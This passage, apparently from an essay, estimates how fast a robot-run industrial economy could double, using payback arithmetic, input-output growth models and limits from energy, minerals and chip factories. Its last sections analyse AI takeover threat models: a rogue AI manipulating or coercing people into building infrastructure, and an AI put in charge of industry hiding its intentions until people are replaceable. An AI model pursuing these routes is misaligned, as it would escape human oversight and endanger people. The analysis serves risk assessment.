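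Their other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year.

If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in 100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months.

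This is too fast, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A company might normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one year, and its cost per robot would rise tenfold. New factories also take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers could roughly halve the cost of a robot, which brings the estimate back to about a year. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", so their conclusion is imprecise.

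Current robots fall far short of these assumptions. A robot that worked 12 hours a day at one third of human speed would do half as much as a labourer on an eight-hour shift. Its work would be worth about $20,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would take five years to pay for itself. Robots that wear out sooner could never reproduce in this way.

### The growth of a whole economy

Input-output tables give a better estimate because they include the mines, power stations and other suppliers that a single factory depends on. Let *x* be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides this output into three uses:

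*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is the materials and services that industries use up, such as the steel in a car. *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gBx* is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate *g*. *A*, *D* and *B* are tables of numbers from government data. The calculation finds the mix of industries that gives the highest *g*. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *g*.

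The series adds one complication after another. With factories running around the clock, apart from necessary maintenance, the results are:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate *g* per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and chips | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Time to build factories and equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
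| Some output going to people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect. The table assumes that each robot costs $30,000. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, the figure in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years. The limit on growth is the time that factories, power stations and heavy machines take to produce more of themselves.

These calculations assume current production methods, which companies designed around expensive human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers methods suited to cheap robot labour, such as building machines that cost less but wear out sooner, and leaving out offices for human staff. It estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with these methods.

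Delays in construction become more important at that speed. If capital would grow at a rate *a* without delays, but each new machine takes τ years to start working, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a*e^(−*g*τ).

With *a* = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, *g* is 0.59 and the doubling time is 14 months. If machines became twice as productive, *a* would be 1.6, but the doubling time would fall to about eight and a half months rather than halving to seven. Some delays have a physical minimum, however intelligent the managers are. Concrete takes time to harden, and a new chip factory needs time before most of its chips work.

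Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Electricity generation is probably a better measure of the machine economy's size than the number of robots, since every factory needs power.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as production becomes cheaper, and think the doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks. They point out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But the growth rates of small animals are weak evidence that an industry with mines and chip factories could grow as fast.

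### From 40,000 robots to 10 million

Companies shipped close to 40,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Going from 40,000 robots to ten million takes eight doublings, since

40,000 × 2⁸ = 10.24 million.

The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 years |
| 1 year | 8 years |
| 2 years | 16 years |

Growth might also accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the last two would take three months each. All eight doublings would then take five years instead of eight.

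Robots could not start this process alone. Even at their best, 40,000 of today's humanoids would do the work of about 33,000 people, too few to staff the factories for ten million robots a year, let alone their suppliers. People and conventional factories would have to supply most of the early doublings. They might not need the feedback loop to reach ten million. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work, conventional factories could plausibly be making at least five million humanoids a year in 2030.

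Robots also have to last long enough. If a robot lasts *L* years on average and the fleet doubles every *T* years, factories must make

(ln 2 ÷ *T*) + (1 ÷ *L*)

new robots a year for each one in service. With *T* = 1 and *L* = 5, this comes to about 0.9. If robots lasted only a month, it would be 12.7, and almost all the new robots would replace broken ones.

Ten million robots might not be enough for self-sufficiency either. Working 20 hours a day at human speed, they would do the work of 25 million people on eight-hour shifts, which is within Cotra's guess of tens of millions. At one third of human speed, they would do the work of about eight million, which is below that range.

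### What could slow the growth

Minerals would probably slow growth only a little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that after several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, because companies would have used up the best deposits. Mining is such a small part of the economy that the higher costs of these four metals and iron together would reduce *g* by only about 0.02 a year.

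Energy is a larger obstacle. Making enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, though a rogue AI might not care about that except where heat damaged its machines. If the economy ran entirely on solar power with batteries, *g* would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 before accounting for construction delays, and the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 18 months. Nuclear power would allow slightly faster growth than solar.

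Chip factories are probably the weakest part of the calculation. The tables record what a factory buys but not the knowledge of the people who run it, so in the model a new chip factory is just another combination of buildings and machines. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge, an AI could have plenty of steel, electricity and robots and still run short of chips.

People might also choose to stop the growth. Binder thinks regulation would only delay it, because a country that allowed the robots would become much richer than one that banned them, and "someone would say yes". That is plausible while people expect to own the robots and share the profits, but much less so once they learn that a rogue AI controls the robots. Governments would then have strong reasons to cut power lines, block ports and bomb chip factories. None of the growth calculations includes sabotage, and an industry whose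 parts all depend on one another would be vulnerable to it.

### A hidden AI and an AI that people have put in charge

A rogue AI could not build an economy like this in secret. At $30,000 each, ten million robots would cost $300 billion. Each would use about one kilowatt while working, so together they could need ten gigawatts, as much as about ten large nuclear reactors produce. The mines, chip factories and power stations needed to build and run them would be even harder to hide.

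A hidden AI might keep a small site running for years with spare parts and a few capable robots, but it would not be self-sufficient, because it could not replace its chips once the spares ran out. To become self-sufficient, it would need people to build the infrastructure it lacked. Cotra notes that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into doing this, perhaps without anyone else knowing. That might work for a data centre or a robot factory, but it is hard to imagine for an entire supply chain.

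An AI that people had put in charge of industry would face none of these difficulties. Companies and governments would build the robots, factories and power stations openly, for profit or to compete with rivals. The AI would only have to hide its intentions. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner.

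It might also be hard to tell when the AI no longer needed people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. An AI that managed every factory might find out before any government did. One test would be to keep people out of a chip factory or power station for a month and record what stopped. But passing would show only that the robots could manage for a month with outside suppliers, not that they could replace machines that wore out.
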